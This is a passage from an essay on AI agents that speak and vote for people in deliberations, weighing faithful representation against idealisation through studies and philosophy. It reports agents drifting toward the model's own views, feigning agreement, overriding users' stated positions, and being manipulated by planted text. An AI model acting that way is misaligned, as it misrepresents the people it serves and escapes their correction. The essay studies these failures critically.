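The clearest evidence on this question comes from Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. They put agents with Korean personas into groups of six to discuss policy questions for three rounds. Some groups started with everyone on one side, some with everyone on the other, and some evenly split. On six of seven questions, all three kinds of group ended with nearly the same split of opinion, sometimes with a majority for a position that nobody had held at the start. The groups ended on the side that most of the personas had picked when the model answered for them in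 a survey. On five questions, the real Korean public's split lay outside the range of the groups' final splits.

Jang and colleagues also ran each discussion as a "sealed monologue", in which an agent saw only its own earlier turns. In five of six models, the groups finished in almost the same place as they had in the ordinary discussions. Although the agents in those discussions quoted each other and answered objections, most of their changes in position would have happened without the other agents. A transcript in which Ana's agent hears a good argument and then changes its position is therefore weak evidence that the argument caused the change.

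*The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that agents' final positions stayed close to those the underlying model favours. Flechtner also cites a 2024 study by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which agents playing partisans shifted towards the model's own view during debates.

How far an agent drifts depends on the model. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) gave groups of ten agents one-sentence personas with firm opinions for or against subsidies for electric vehicles. When the agents answered a questionnaire 20 times without discussion, all of them stayed on their side. After 20 rounds of discussion, the two camps were still separate with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, but only 60% of the Claude Opus 5 agents were on the side they had started on. GPT-4.1's supporters of subsidies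 also became more extreme, moving from 0.67 to 0.91 on a scale that ends at 1. At a residents' meeting, an agent that drifts this way could turn Ana's mild opposition into a firm refusal.

These people were invented and described in one sentence each, and an agent given two hours of interview material might hold its position more steadily. But the result also shows that holding a position and influencing others are separate abilities. In Anthis and colleagues' budget discussions, Claude Opus 5's agents had the most influence.

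Some models hardly change their positions during discussion. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) had two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions, and in over 90% of comparisons their final choice was the same as their first. This is consistent with drift towards the default, because Qian's models had no one to represent and so started from their own defaults. Each could also see its first answer throughout, which may also have limited their movement, since Jang and colleagues found that restating an agent's starting position in one line sharply reduced how far it moved.

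The amount of agreement the models expressed did change in Qian's discussions. They reported strong agreement in at least 70% of their replies when Qian told them to be friendly, but in fewer than 20% when told to be hostile. Ana's neighbours could leave the meeting believing they had persuaded her agent when it was only being polite.

A developer could use Jang and colleagues' finding to stop drift by reminding the agent before every turn that Ana opposes the charge. But an agent that never changes its opinion misrepresents anyone who would have changed theirs, and it can't really take part in deliberation. The better test is whether the agent and the person change by the same amount after the same conversation. Chuang and colleagues measured this, and their fine-tuned twins still made errors in predicting how people's opinions would change.

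### A real deliberative poll

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public answers a survey, receives balanced information, discusses it, and is surveyed again. Jang and colleagues compared the real panel with 498 agents on each of six models. They built each agent from a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, without telling it what that person thought about the reactors.

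| Stage | Real panel in favour of resuming | Agents in favour, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0% | 28.7–89.0% |
| After reading about both sides | 59.3% | 34.0–63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6–49.1% |
| After a sealed monologue instead | – | 27.9–48.6% |
| After discussion, with a reminder of the respondent's first answer | – | 43.2–53.8% |

The percentages leave out anyone who didn't choose a side. The panel's overall split barely moved during its three-day session, while the agents' split moved by up to 18 points. All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, even though every model, when asked directly, correctly said that the real panel had recommended resuming it. Replacing the reactors' name with a fictional one didn't bring any model more than two points closer to the panel.

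The comparison is limited because the real session had expert presentations, moderators and questions, while the agents read short summaries and spoke three times each. The panel's total could also have stayed steady because many people changed their minds in opposite directions. Jang and colleagues couldn't check this because the organisers never released individual answers from the later surveys.

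More importantly for proxy agents, this was a test of demographic simulation. Agents given only a person's age, job and party unsurprisingly got the starting opinions wrong, and an interview would probably have helped. Reminding agents of each respondent's first answer brought the final totals closer to the real ones, but mostly because the agents took whichever side was in the reminder.

Another experiment is more relevant to Ana because it tested how agents react to an argument. Jang and colleagues showed each agent the same argument against its current position and varied only the argument's stated source. In every model, fewer agents switched sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no stated source. When it was attributed to the agent's own previous turn, between 81% and 93% switched. So if Ana's agent concedes too much in the first round, that concession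 may affect what it does next more than anything her neighbours write.

### What drops out of the discussion

Ana's agent can also keep her position but drop her reason for it. Wan and colleagues broke down 1,754 ethical dilemmas and news issues into short factual statements, and GPT-5 marked those that could change someone's judgement. They gave each agent some of the facts and a yes-or-no position, then checked which facts the agents still mentioned after each of three rounds. By the end, agents using GPT-4.1 had stopped mentioning up to 72% of the important facts. Those using Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 had dropped between 22% and 38%.

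This measure is harsh, because people at a meeting don't repeat every fact in every round. But agents often work towards a final text, and a fact that nobody has mentioned recently is less likely to be in it. The time of the first bus, for example, could be replaced by a general remark about "the needs of commuters". A hostile participant can also manipulate agents by planting misleading text in the discussion they read.

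### How Habermolt combines opinions

Habermolt avoids some of these problems because its agents don't debate in rounds. An agent first interviews its user and saves what seems worth remembering in a text document, its memory. It then checks for open discussions as often as the user chooses and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient. In each one, it writes a short opinion on the user's behalf and ranks the statements that other agents have proposed as a group position. If it thinks an important view is missing, it can add a statement. The user can also send the agent to a particular discussion, and it then interviews them about the topic before joining.

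The platform picks the winner by the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. One statement beats another if most agents rank it higher, and a statement that beats all the others wins. Sometimes no statement does, for example when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of these majorities and judges each by its narrowest majority.

Discussions can stay open indefinitely, so new statements keep arriving after agents have submitted their rankings. Habermolt places each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the agent returns and moves it. Until then, the system may count a user as lukewarm about a statement that neither they nor their agent has read. Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions and rankings at any time, though few have done so.

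Low and colleagues wanted to know whether opinions written from memory represented users as well as those written after an interview on the topic. They had no direct measure, so they looked at how similar the opinions within a discussion were. A program turned each text into a list of numbers, and for each pair of lists, a and b, they calculated the cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

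Similarity is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction and lower when they diverge. The 766 opinions agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, while the 33 they wrote after a topic interview averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is".

Low and colleagues suspect that agents fall back on the model's default view when their memory contains nothing relevant. Two other results support this explanation. Agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, produced opinions just as similar (0.747), so the cause is probably not a quirk of one model. Agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions either, which fits the explanation because a long document about Ana's life may still contain nothing about road pricing.

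Diversity is an imperfect sign of fidelity, though. People on the same platform may agree, and accurate agents would then write similar opinions. An agent that invented an eccentric view for its user would make the discussion more diverse but represent its user worse. The measure also doesn't separate wording from position. "Ana supports the charge" and "Ana opposes the charge" are nearly the same text, while two people who oppose the charge for different reasons may write very different texts.

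The comparison is also weak. Low and colleagues argue that differences between users can't explain the whole gap, but users who complete an interview may well have more unusual opinions than those who let their agents write from memory. With only 33 opinions, a few such users could affect the result. It would be more convincing to interview users after their agents had written from memory, and then ask them which of the two opinions was closer to their own.

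Low and colleagues also compared Habermolt's method of choosing a group statement with nine others, using ten discussions from the platform. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the agents' users and how easily a policymaker could act on it. They judged representation by comparing each statement with a plain summary written by a single model.

| How the statement was produced | Preferred to the plain summary (GPT / Claude judge) | Ease of acting on it, from 1 to 5 (GPT / Claude judge) |
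|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's statements and rankings | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that the two aims conflict. A statement that names a body, a deadline and a sum of money will lose the support of some people who would have accepted a general principle. The conflict is clear in the GPT judge's scores, but the Claude judge rated the specific statement almost as representative as Habermolt's and nearly twice as easy to act on, so the size of the conflict depends heavily on the judge. Both judges worked from the agents' notes and opinions, not from the users themselves, so if an agent had written the model's default opinion for Ana, a statement that matched it would count as representing her.

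### How hard should an agent argue?

Even an agent that knows Ana's views perfectly must decide how hard to argue for them. Anthis and colleagues tested how much this matters in their 5,947 budget discussions between agents representing simulated personas. They randomly set each agent's message length, from 5 to 100 words, and how cooperative and analytical it should be, each on a scale from 1 to 10. They also varied whether the agent stated its persona's preferred percentages.

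In the original experiment, giving figures increased an agent's influence, as did writing longer messages, cooperating less and speaking later. More analytical arguments made no difference. Anthis and colleagues repeated the experiment with 6,000 discussions among agents on five Gemini models, and the same factors mattered. The effects in that repeat are listed below, in percentage points of similarity between the persona's budget and the group's. The values for message length and cooperation extend the average effect across the whole range of settings.

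| Difference between two agents | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| Taking part in the group at all | 6.2 |
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Cooperation score of 1 instead of 10 | 3.1 |
| Stating preferred percentages | 2.5 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |

If these effects add up, a wordy and stubborn agent would bring the budget about 6.5 points closer to its persona's wishes than a brief and obliging one. That is as much as the persona gained from having an agent in the group at all. The best and worst of the five Gemini models differed by only 1.3 points. However, a language model drafted the group's budget after each round, and it may have given long messages more weight than residents would.

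How easily an agent gave up its persona's opinion also depended partly on a cooperation score that Anthis and colleagues drew at random. Their instructions allowed agents to change the position they argued for, especially if the discussion disproved the persona's reason for holding it. An agent with a score of 1 was told to concede only to an objectively stronger argument, while one with a score of 10 could openly change its position.

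They did include one useful safeguard. An agent could predict that its persona would accept a proposal but couldn't accept on the persona's behalf. Under that rule, Ana's agent could tell the meeting that she would probably agree to the charge if an earlier bus started next year, and offer to ask her. The neighbours would learn that a deal was possible, and the minutes wouldn't record a concession she never made.

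An interview about road pricing wouldn't show whether Ana's cooperation score should be 3 or 8. The agent could faithfully copy how she behaves at meetings, but Anthis and colleagues point out that speaking time in human groups often depends on status and gender. If Ana says little because people tend to talk over her, an agent that copies her will say little too, and she will lose one of the main advantages of sending an agent.

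Giving every agent the same message length and manner would remove that inequality, but it would also make Ana's mild objection sound as urgent as that of a neighbour whose shop might close. Letting users choose these settings would allow for such differences, but anyone who had seen the results above would choose long messages and little cooperation. Until everybody did so, people who had left the settings alone would lose influence even though their views hadn't changed. Once everybody did, most of the advantage would vanish and the discussion would be worse.

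Anthis and colleagues suggest a speaking budget, which might let each agent speak up to ten times, when it chooses. Ana's agent could then save its turns for the bus timetable and leave the number-plate cameras to people who care about them. Nobody has tested whether this would make influence fairer, and the agent would still need to know how much the timetable matters to her.

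## Should the agent speak for the person as they are?

Ana believes the price is €10 a day, but it is €5. Even an agent that knew exactly how much the bus timetable matters to her would have to decide what to do about this mistake. Supporters of fidelity think the agent should still present her as an opponent, because she is one. They don't think it should tell the meeting that the price is €10, but it can report that Ana believes this without endorsing the figure.

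### Whose words are they?

When Ana's agent speaks at the meeting, her neighbours will treat its words as hers. She will have to answer for those words afterwards, so it seems right that she should decide what the agent says.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues more precisely that a delegate acting with someone's authority exercises that person's entitlement and has none of its own. It compares delegates to medical surrogates, who make decisions for patients who can't. Blocking a surrogate amounts to blocking the patient. But a delegate can overstep its authority, and agency law sets limits on this. By this reasoning, Ana's right to speak at the meeting covers an agent that opposes the charge for her, but not one that argues for the charge on its own judgement.

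Pitkin's theory of representation gives this argument partial support. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she thought the delegate and trustee views were each partly right. A representative must serve the person's interest and may act without instructions, but the person should not object "to what is done in his name". Ana's agent could therefore make a point about shift workers that had never occurred to her, but if it backed the charge, she would probably object when she read the minutes.

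Branwen's first principle in *Guardian Angels* is "Enhancement, not Replacement": a personal model should amplify its user and never substitute for them for somebody else's benefit. It also shouldn't steer the user in directions that don't come from the user, and it should be willing to say rude or heretical things if the user would. Yet Branwen wants users to read its work and think "that is what I would have said—but better". Looking up the time of the first bus would enhance Ana's case, while dropping her case because the air-quality figures are persuasive would replace it. It is harder to say which the agent is doing if it finds a stronger argument against the charge that Ana has never used and might not accept, such as its effect on the poor.

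A person can also authorise an agent that differs from them. Ghose, in *Is that what I think like?*, describes building an AI version of the philosopher Peter Singer with Singer's help. Singer found that an early version got his views right but his style wrong, and complained that it used "delves", a word he dislikes. A colleague later found the AI less confrontational than Singer, and Singer agreed. Ghose, who calls the AI a portrait, had instructed it to be friendly. Singer still seems to think it is good enough for the public.

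Ana could likewise tell her agent to correct her figures and vote accordingly, and it would then be acting within its authority. So the argument from authority shows that the person should decide whether their agent resembles them, which makes fidelity the sensible default when they haven't decided.

### What Ana can check

Anyone can find out whether Ana opposes the charge by asking her, but they can't ask a version of her who has spent a month reading about traffic and air quality, because that version doesn't exist. Branwen makes the user the only judge of a personal model's accuracy, and users can judge it only against the views they have.

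Political scientists have made a similar choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many study people's expressed preferences rather than their interests because theorists have no agreed definition of interests that researchers could measure. Convenience is a poor reason to choose a goal. A better reason here is that Ana can't correct her agent if she can't tell when it has misjudged her.

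This argument is weaker against small corrections. Ana's agent can tell her the price and ask her again, so that correction is almost as easy to check as her present opinion. Larger changes that an agent claims she would make are harder to check.

### One person, one opinion

*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes a scheme much like Hidalgo's, in which every citizen has an AI delegate that votes according to that citizen's preferences. Each person's opinion would still count once, however much or little they know.

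Suppose 1,000 residents have agents, and 600 of the residents oppose the charge. If the agents predict that one in five opponents would support it on reflection and vote accordingly, they will cast 480 votes against and 520 in favour. The charge passes, although nobody has changed their mind. A citizens' assembly could produce the same swing, but those 120 people would have changed their own minds and could explain why. If most of the agents run on the same model, all 120 switched votes may also reflect that one model's opinion.

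Faithful agents wouldn't make people equal either. Gudiño-Rosero mentions a digital twin of LinkedIn's founder, Reid Hoffman, trained on data that included many of his books. Most people have written far less, and this disparity is a problem for equal representation. But idealising agents need the same data. The less data an agent has about Ana, the more its improved version of her has to come from the model. The better remedy is to interview people who have written little.

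### Improving people and ruling them

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described how concern for people's freedom can become an excuse to rule them. It begins with the reasonable thought that people want to be their own masters but their impulses can get in the way. This splits a person into a higher, rational self and a lower one. Somebody else can then claim to know what the higher self wants, ignore what the person says, and insist that the person has really chosen the opposite.

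Berlin accepted that overriding people's wishes for their own good is sometimes justified, but he objected to pretending that they had agreed. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if they were different with what they actually choose. By that standard, a trustee that says "Ana opposes the charge, but it would be good for her" is more honest than an idealising agent that lists her as a supporter. An idealising agent could avoid Berlin's criticism by saying that Ana opposes the plan but would probably support it if she knew the price. That would keep her objection on the record, but the agent would still have to choose how to vote.

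Berlin was writing about political theories that had helped to justify tyranny, and a wrong vote at a residents' meeting is a much smaller matter. But one company could supply agents to millions of people. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) warn that the firms that dominate search, shopping and social media may come to control people's agents too. A firm could build rules and nudges into the agents to monitor its users and stop them from doing things it disapproves of, whether or not it had any right to. Kapoor and colleagues call instead for "agent advocates", which users would control and which would act only for them, as a lawyer acts for a client, rather than going between two parties as a matchmaker does.

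This is mainly an argument about who controls the agent. Kapoor and colleagues write about users' interests, which an agent advocate could serve as a trustee. They also acknowledge that nobody has fully solved how to make an agent loyal. Fidelity would help by making disloyalty easier to notice. If Ana's agent may depart from her views only on her instructions, any other departure is a fault. If it may depart whenever it predicts that she would benefit, a vote for the charge might reflect her welfare or the profits of the firm that sells the cameras, and she would have trouble telling which.

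An agent's fidelity can also make it harder for the person to disagree with it. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that claiming to embody the people's will perfectly is worse than representing it imperfectly, because anyone who objects then seems to be opposing their own will. They are discussing whole populations, but the same could happen to one person. If Ana's agent had predicted her last 50 votes correctly, the chair might trust it over Ana when she arrived late and disagreed with it. Even with that record, the agent must give way to her at once.

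### Mistakes, conflicts and wording

The most common objection to fidelity is that people are often wrong about the facts. In Ana's case, the agent could honestly tell the meeting that she opposes the charge because of the bus and is worried about the cost, but that she may have had a higher figure in mind. If she wouldn't want her neighbours to know about the mistake, the agent could mention only the bus and tell her afterwards what it left out and why.

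Some people's opinions rest entirely on a mistake, and a faithful agent will still vote for those opinions, harming everyone else. Supporters of fidelity can answer that democracies already count such votes, but agents could add many more, because many badly informed people don't vote now and an agent could vote on their behalf on every issue.

A person's own views can also conflict. Many people want cheaper housing but oppose new building on their own street. Ana might want cleaner air in the centre and also want to drive there for free. She hasn't yet decided how to trade one off against the other, but she could tell the meeting about both wishes, and her agent can do the same. If the agent presented her as simply opposed to the plan, the meeting might not think to propose an exemption for people whose shifts start before the first bus. The conflict becomes a problem only when the agent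 has to cast a single vote for her.

A person's answer can also depend on how the question is worded. In an example from Low and Duys, an agent interviews a parent about banning social media for under-15s. The parent leans towards a ban if asked how worried they are about children's mental health online, but against one if asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. Revel and Pénigaud add that people may vote differently in secret and in public, and neither vote is obviously the real one. Secrecy protects voters from pressure, while openness makes them answerable. Some political theorists, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls constructivists, go further and hold that being represented helps to form people's preferences.

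An agent can partly deal with this by asking the question both ways. If Ana opposes the charge each time, her opposition is fairly solid. If her answer changes, the agent represents her faithfully by reporting that she is torn. Idealisation has the same difficulty, because somebody has to choose the wording of the information and arguments meant to improve her views.

### Questions Ana has never considered

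The hardest objection is that the person may have no view for the agent to represent faithfully. Revel and Pénigaud note that people often lack ready, informed opinions. Ana has none on the neighbour's offer of an earlier bus from next year, so her agent has to extrapolate if it answers at all.

An agent that only repeated what its person has said would be silent for most of any real discussion, so a faithful agent has to extrapolate. It can do this without idealising the person if it applies their views, unchanged, to questions they haven't considered. That extends their views, whereas the agent revises them if it replaces something the person does think with something it expects they would come to think.

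The agent extends Ana's view if it tells the meeting that a bus next year would leave her with the same problem for months. It revises her priorities if it says she should accept the delay because cleaner air matters more than her commute. When an extension is wrong, the agent has made a mistake about Ana, whereas a revision means it disagrees with her.

Some extensions follow logically from what a person has said. Suppose Ana prefers an earlier bus to a discount, and a discount to free entry on Fridays. If her preferences are consistent, she must also prefer the bus to free Fridays, even though nobody has asked her. But her answers don't settle whether she would prefer the bus to getting both the discount and free Fridays.

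Language models are bad at noticing this difference. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested four models on questions about lists of preferences. The models did much worse when the lists didn't determine an answer than when they did. When neither of two packages was clearly better item by item, all four models almost always chose the one containing the most preferred item, even if the other had 20 items. They seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption. An agent that reasoned this way would accept almost any deal that included Ana's bus.

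Adding a "not enough information" option helped on some tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro got better at spotting unanswerable questions, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet also chose the option for questions it could have answered. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

Strict logic supports few conclusions about a person's political views. Ana's complaint about the first bus makes it likely, though not certain, that she would dislike a plan to cut night buses, but an agent limited to what follows with certainty would have to stay silent about that too. Most useful extensions are probable inferences like this one, so a faithful agent should say how sure it is and what the inference is based on.

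It can also be hard to tell extending a person's views from revising them. Suppose Ana has always said that polluters should pay. An agent could reasonably extend that principle to a new factory levy. The principle also implies that she should support the road charge, but she already has a different opinion about that. She may have overlooked an inconsistency, or she may never have meant the principle to cover people with no bus. An agent that used her principle to overrule her opinion would be revising her views, even though it had used only her own words.

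### When the agent isn't sure

An agent that has too little information about the person can ask them, state its uncertainty or abstain. Low and Duys want agents to learn to distinguish having a real basis for speaking from guessing. Branwen goes further, writing that a personal model "that never asks is not trustworthy". The aim would be to avoid unnecessary interruptions while still asking a few hard questions a day.

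People seem to want this from AI assistants. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) had three people read each of 500 conversations, in five languages, and pick the reply they preferred. The user's preference was established in some conversations, and had become uncertain or been revised in others. The researchers then tested eight models, which first wrote their own replies and then chose from four, two of which were suitable.

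| The user's preference | Judges who preferred acting on it directly | Suitable replies when models wrote their own | Suitable replies when models chose from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.4% | 83.1% | 90.3% |
| Uncertain | 8.5% | 36.9% | 82.4% |
| Revised | 6.2% | 47.9% | 83.5% |

When the preference was uncertain, the judges' choices were split almost evenly between asking for more information, checking whether the preference still held, and offering options without committing to one. The models could usually recognise a suitable reply, but the replies they wrote mostly acted on the old preference. An agent that did the same would keep fighting the charge on Ana's behalf after her opposition had begun to soften.

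General advice in the prompt didn't reliably fix this. But when Dey and colleagues told the models exactly which approach to take, the models followed the instruction 95% of the time. A developer could therefore have one step decide whether to speak, hedge or ask, and a second step write the message. The conversations were artificial, though, and concerned the preferences people mention to a chatbot, such as liking savoury food. The judges also didn't have to answer the questions they wanted the assistant to ask, and someone on shift might be less keen to be asked them.

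If Ana doesn't reply, her agent can still take part without voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theorist Suzanne Dovi's distinction between attending, speaking and voting, each of which a representative can choose to do or not do. Ana's agent could explain the problem with the bus, say that it doesn't know what she would think of a delay, and not cast her vote.

Abstaining can still decide the outcome, however. Suppose two neighbours support the charge, one opposes it, and a tie means that it fails. The charge fails if Ana's agent votes against it, but passes by two votes to one if the agent abstains. If the rule instead required support from more than half of those present, abstaining would block the charge, because only two of the four would have supported it. The agent therefore needs to check the voting rule before treating abstention as the cautious choice.

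Abstention could also undo the equality that fidelity is meant to protect. Agents for people who have supplied little data would often abstain, while an agent for someone who has published many books would vote on everything. Asking the people with little data more questions would narrow the gap.

### Her conclusion or her concern

At €10, Ana's opposition to the charge and her worry about the cost are both reasons for the agent to argue against it. At €5 the two may conflict, and the agent has to decide which represents her better.

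There is a good case for the agent representing Ana's concern rather than her verdict. The theorist Iris Marion Young, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counted people's values, principles and priorities as their opinions. By that definition, Ana's wish to keep her travel affordable is closer to an opinion than her verdict on one proposal is. The concern is also more useful in a discussion. If somebody suggests a €60 monthly pass, an agent that knows about her concern can point out that she would otherwise pay about €108 a month, so the pass would nearly halve her costs but would not get her to work on time.

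But an agent can state a person's concerns more and more broadly. Ana doesn't want to pay €50 a week. More broadly, she wants to have money left at the end of the month, and more broadly still, she wants a good life. Each step gives the agent more freedom to decide what she ought to support. By the last one, it could argue for anything it thought was good for her and claim to be respecting her deepest wishes, which is what Berlin warned about. The agent should therefore keep to concerns that Ana herself has expressed, at about the level of detail she used.

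Even then, her concern about cost may not determine whether she would support the charge at the correct price of €25 a week. If she has said she could manage €30, her objection on cost disappears. If she has said only that €50 is too much, the agent doesn't know what she thinks of €25, and supporting the charge on her behalf would be a guess.

The agent should also treat discussion and voting differently. During the discussion, it should put Ana's concerns first, because the neighbours can do something about a late bus or a high price. When it votes, it should start from her conclusion, since that is her only judgement of the proposal as a whole. The bus still leaves too late, so one of her two reasons still holds and the agent should vote against. If cost had been her only reason, the agent should tell her about the price and wait for her answer before voting.

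## Should the agent speak for the person as they would be on reflection?

Ana's agent can wait for her answer only if the vote can be delayed. If the chair calls the vote while she is still on shift, the agent has information about the charge that she doesn't, and following her instructions could mean voting against what she wants. Supporters of idealisation think the agent should then vote as she would if she had that information. Some would go further than correcting mistakes about prices and have the agent act on any view she would reach on reflection.

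### A representative's judgement

Burke made the classic argument against binding instructions from voters to their representatives in his 1774 *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, replying to a colleague who favoured them. He thought government was a matter of reason and judgement, though he conceded that if it were a matter of will, the voters' will should prevail over their member's. He asked what sort of reason it is "in which the determination precedes the discussion". Voters in Bristol would decide before the debate, and the members who heard the arguments, perhaps three hundred miles away, would have to vote as instructed.

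This applies to agents too. If Ana's agent must oppose the charge whatever anyone says at the meeting, she might as well have voted by post.

But Burke's argument shows only that whoever hears the discussion should be free to respond to it, not that they should respond as the absent person would. Burke told the voters that he would use his own judgement for the good of the whole nation, and they could vote him out. According to an editor's note to Burke's speech, his independence lost him so much support that he withdrew from the 1780 election in Bristol and accepted a safe seat from a patron. Ana didn't choose her agent for its opinions on traffic. If it departs from her opinion, somebody needs to explain how the new opinion is still hers.

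### What a better-informed self would want

Philosophers have offered an explanation while studying what makes something good for a person. On subjective theories of well-being, things are good for people because people want them. But people can want the wrong things by mistake. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. People can also fail to want what they would enjoy, like someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love the taste. Many philosophers, including Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls, have therefore looked to what a person would want if they were well informed.

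Railton (1986) gives an influential version in *Moral Realism*. He imagines an actual person, A, and an idealised counterpart, A+, who is A with complete information about himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and flawless skill at finding means to his ends. For Railton, what is good for A is what A+ "would want his non-idealized self A to want" if he were in A's actual position, rather than what A+ wants for himself.

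Railton's theory asks what a fully informed person would want for their actual self. This is meant to avoid an error that philosophers call the conditional fallacy, as the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) explains. Improving a person can remove the need one is asking about. A fully informed Ana doesn't need a bus timetable because she already knows the times, but the real Ana does. Railton's theory handles this case correctly, because the fully informed Ana would want the real Ana to have the timetable.

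Michael Smith took a similar approach to reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Roughly, Ana has reason to do what a fully rational version of her would want her to do in her actual situation.

If theories like these are right, a trustee and an idealising agent differ much less, because what is good for Ana is what a better-informed Ana would want for her. Some difference remains, because Railton's theory leaves morality out of a person's good, and Sobel notes that such theories have usually excluded some informed desires to allow for self-sacrifice. A well-informed Ana could still back the charge for her neighbours' sake without benefiting from it.

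The political scientist James Fishkin turned a similar idea into a practical method, the deliberative poll. Ordinary polls record people's opinions on issues that most of them have given little attention. Fishkin wants to know what they would think if they were informed and had talked the issue over. He finds out by creating those conditions for real people, whereas an idealising agent has to guess where a person's reflection would lead.

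### Fred and the diamond

The best-known proposal for having a machine guess what people would want on reflection is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In one of its examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but disappoint him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

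In full, humanity's extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals and had "grown up farther together". If Fred knew more, he would choose the right box. If he thought faster, he might also find an easier way to reach a banana than the contraption of ropes and sticks he had planned.

The condition that Fred be more the person he wished he were deals with desires he would rather not have. Fred might decide to kill Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts people but really out of hatred, which Fred himself believes is never a good reason to kill. With less hatred, he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky includes the condition about growing up together because people form their views among other people, not "alone in a padded cell".

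Yudkowsky was writing about a superintelligent AI that would act for humankind as a whole, and "coherent" refers to the points on which people's extrapolated wishes agree. One person's agent doesn't need to find agreement between people, but it could use the three quantities Yudkowsky proposed to describe an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how far the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain about not getting a banana but wouldn't want it if they got it. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. They would readily agree with a short-distance volition, would accept a medium-distance one only after long education and argument, and couldn't make sense of a long-distance one.

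Correcting the price for Ana is a short-distance extrapolation, but predicting that she would back the charge after a month of reading about traffic is medium-distance at best.

Yudkowsky advises that, in everyday life, a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are unreliable at it and too eager to interfere in each other's lives. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligence would need different precautions, but an agent at a residents' meeting today is much more like the person helping a friend. Even Park and colleagues' best agents often got people's present political views wrong, and people's views after reflection are presumably harder to predict.

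Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to give a person's distant, improved self a strong say when it predicts regret, but a much weaker one when it recommends something the present person can't understand. If a person's wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory, he wanted a young AI to leave the problem open and call a programmer rather than guess. Within two days, he had doubts about building in the rule of favouring warnings over recommendations from the start, but it suits a proxy agent well. If Ana's agent expects her to regret opposing the charge, it has a reason to phone her or ask the chair to postpone the vote, but not yet a reason to vote in favour.

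### Five ways to improve Ana

Burke, Railton, Fishkin and Yudkowsky have different improvements in mind. Burke's representative hears the debate and considers everyone's good. Railton's A+ knows all the facts and makes no mistakes in reasoning about means, but needn't be any kinder than A. Fishkin adds discussion with people who disagree, and Yudkowsky adds the person's own ideals. An agent that says what Ana would think "on reflection" has to choose among these improvements, and the choice can change how it votes.

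Correcting Ana's facts changes the least. She learns that the charge is €5, so she worries less about the cost. But the bus still leaves too late, and she remains mildly opposed.

The agent could also remove her contradictions. For example, she believes polluters should pay but wants to drive into the centre for free. She could resolve this by supporting the charge, or by narrowing her principle to polluters who could have taken a bus. Both positions are consistent, so the agent can't infer from consistency alone which she would choose.

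With more time and experience, Ana could come to support the charge or oppose it. After six months of the charge, the roads might be clearer, and she might decide that getting to work fifteen minutes sooner is worth about €108 a month. Or the traffic might be as bad as ever, and she might resent every payment. Her view would depend partly on the traffic, so an agent that claims to know what she would think in six months is also predicting whether the policy will work.

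If Ana had been at the meeting, she might have listened to a neighbour whose son has asthma and accepted a compromise, a charge that exempted people whose shifts start before the first bus. But she would still vote against the original plan.

Finally, the agent could imagine a more impartial Ana, who gives her own €25 a week no more weight than anyone else's. If thousands of people would breathe cleaner air and a few hundred drivers would pay for it, she would probably vote for the charge despite the bus. But a more moral Ana might oppose it if she thought the worst-off should come first, because cleaners on the early shift would pay the same €5 as surgeons. Whoever builds an agent to speak for a more moral Ana therefore has to choose a moral theory for her.

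Combining the improvements doesn't remove the choice, because each can affect the next. If Ana became more impartial before dealing with her contradictions, she would probably keep her principle about polluters. If she dealt with the contradictions first, she might already have narrowed it.

### Correcting a fact and changing a value

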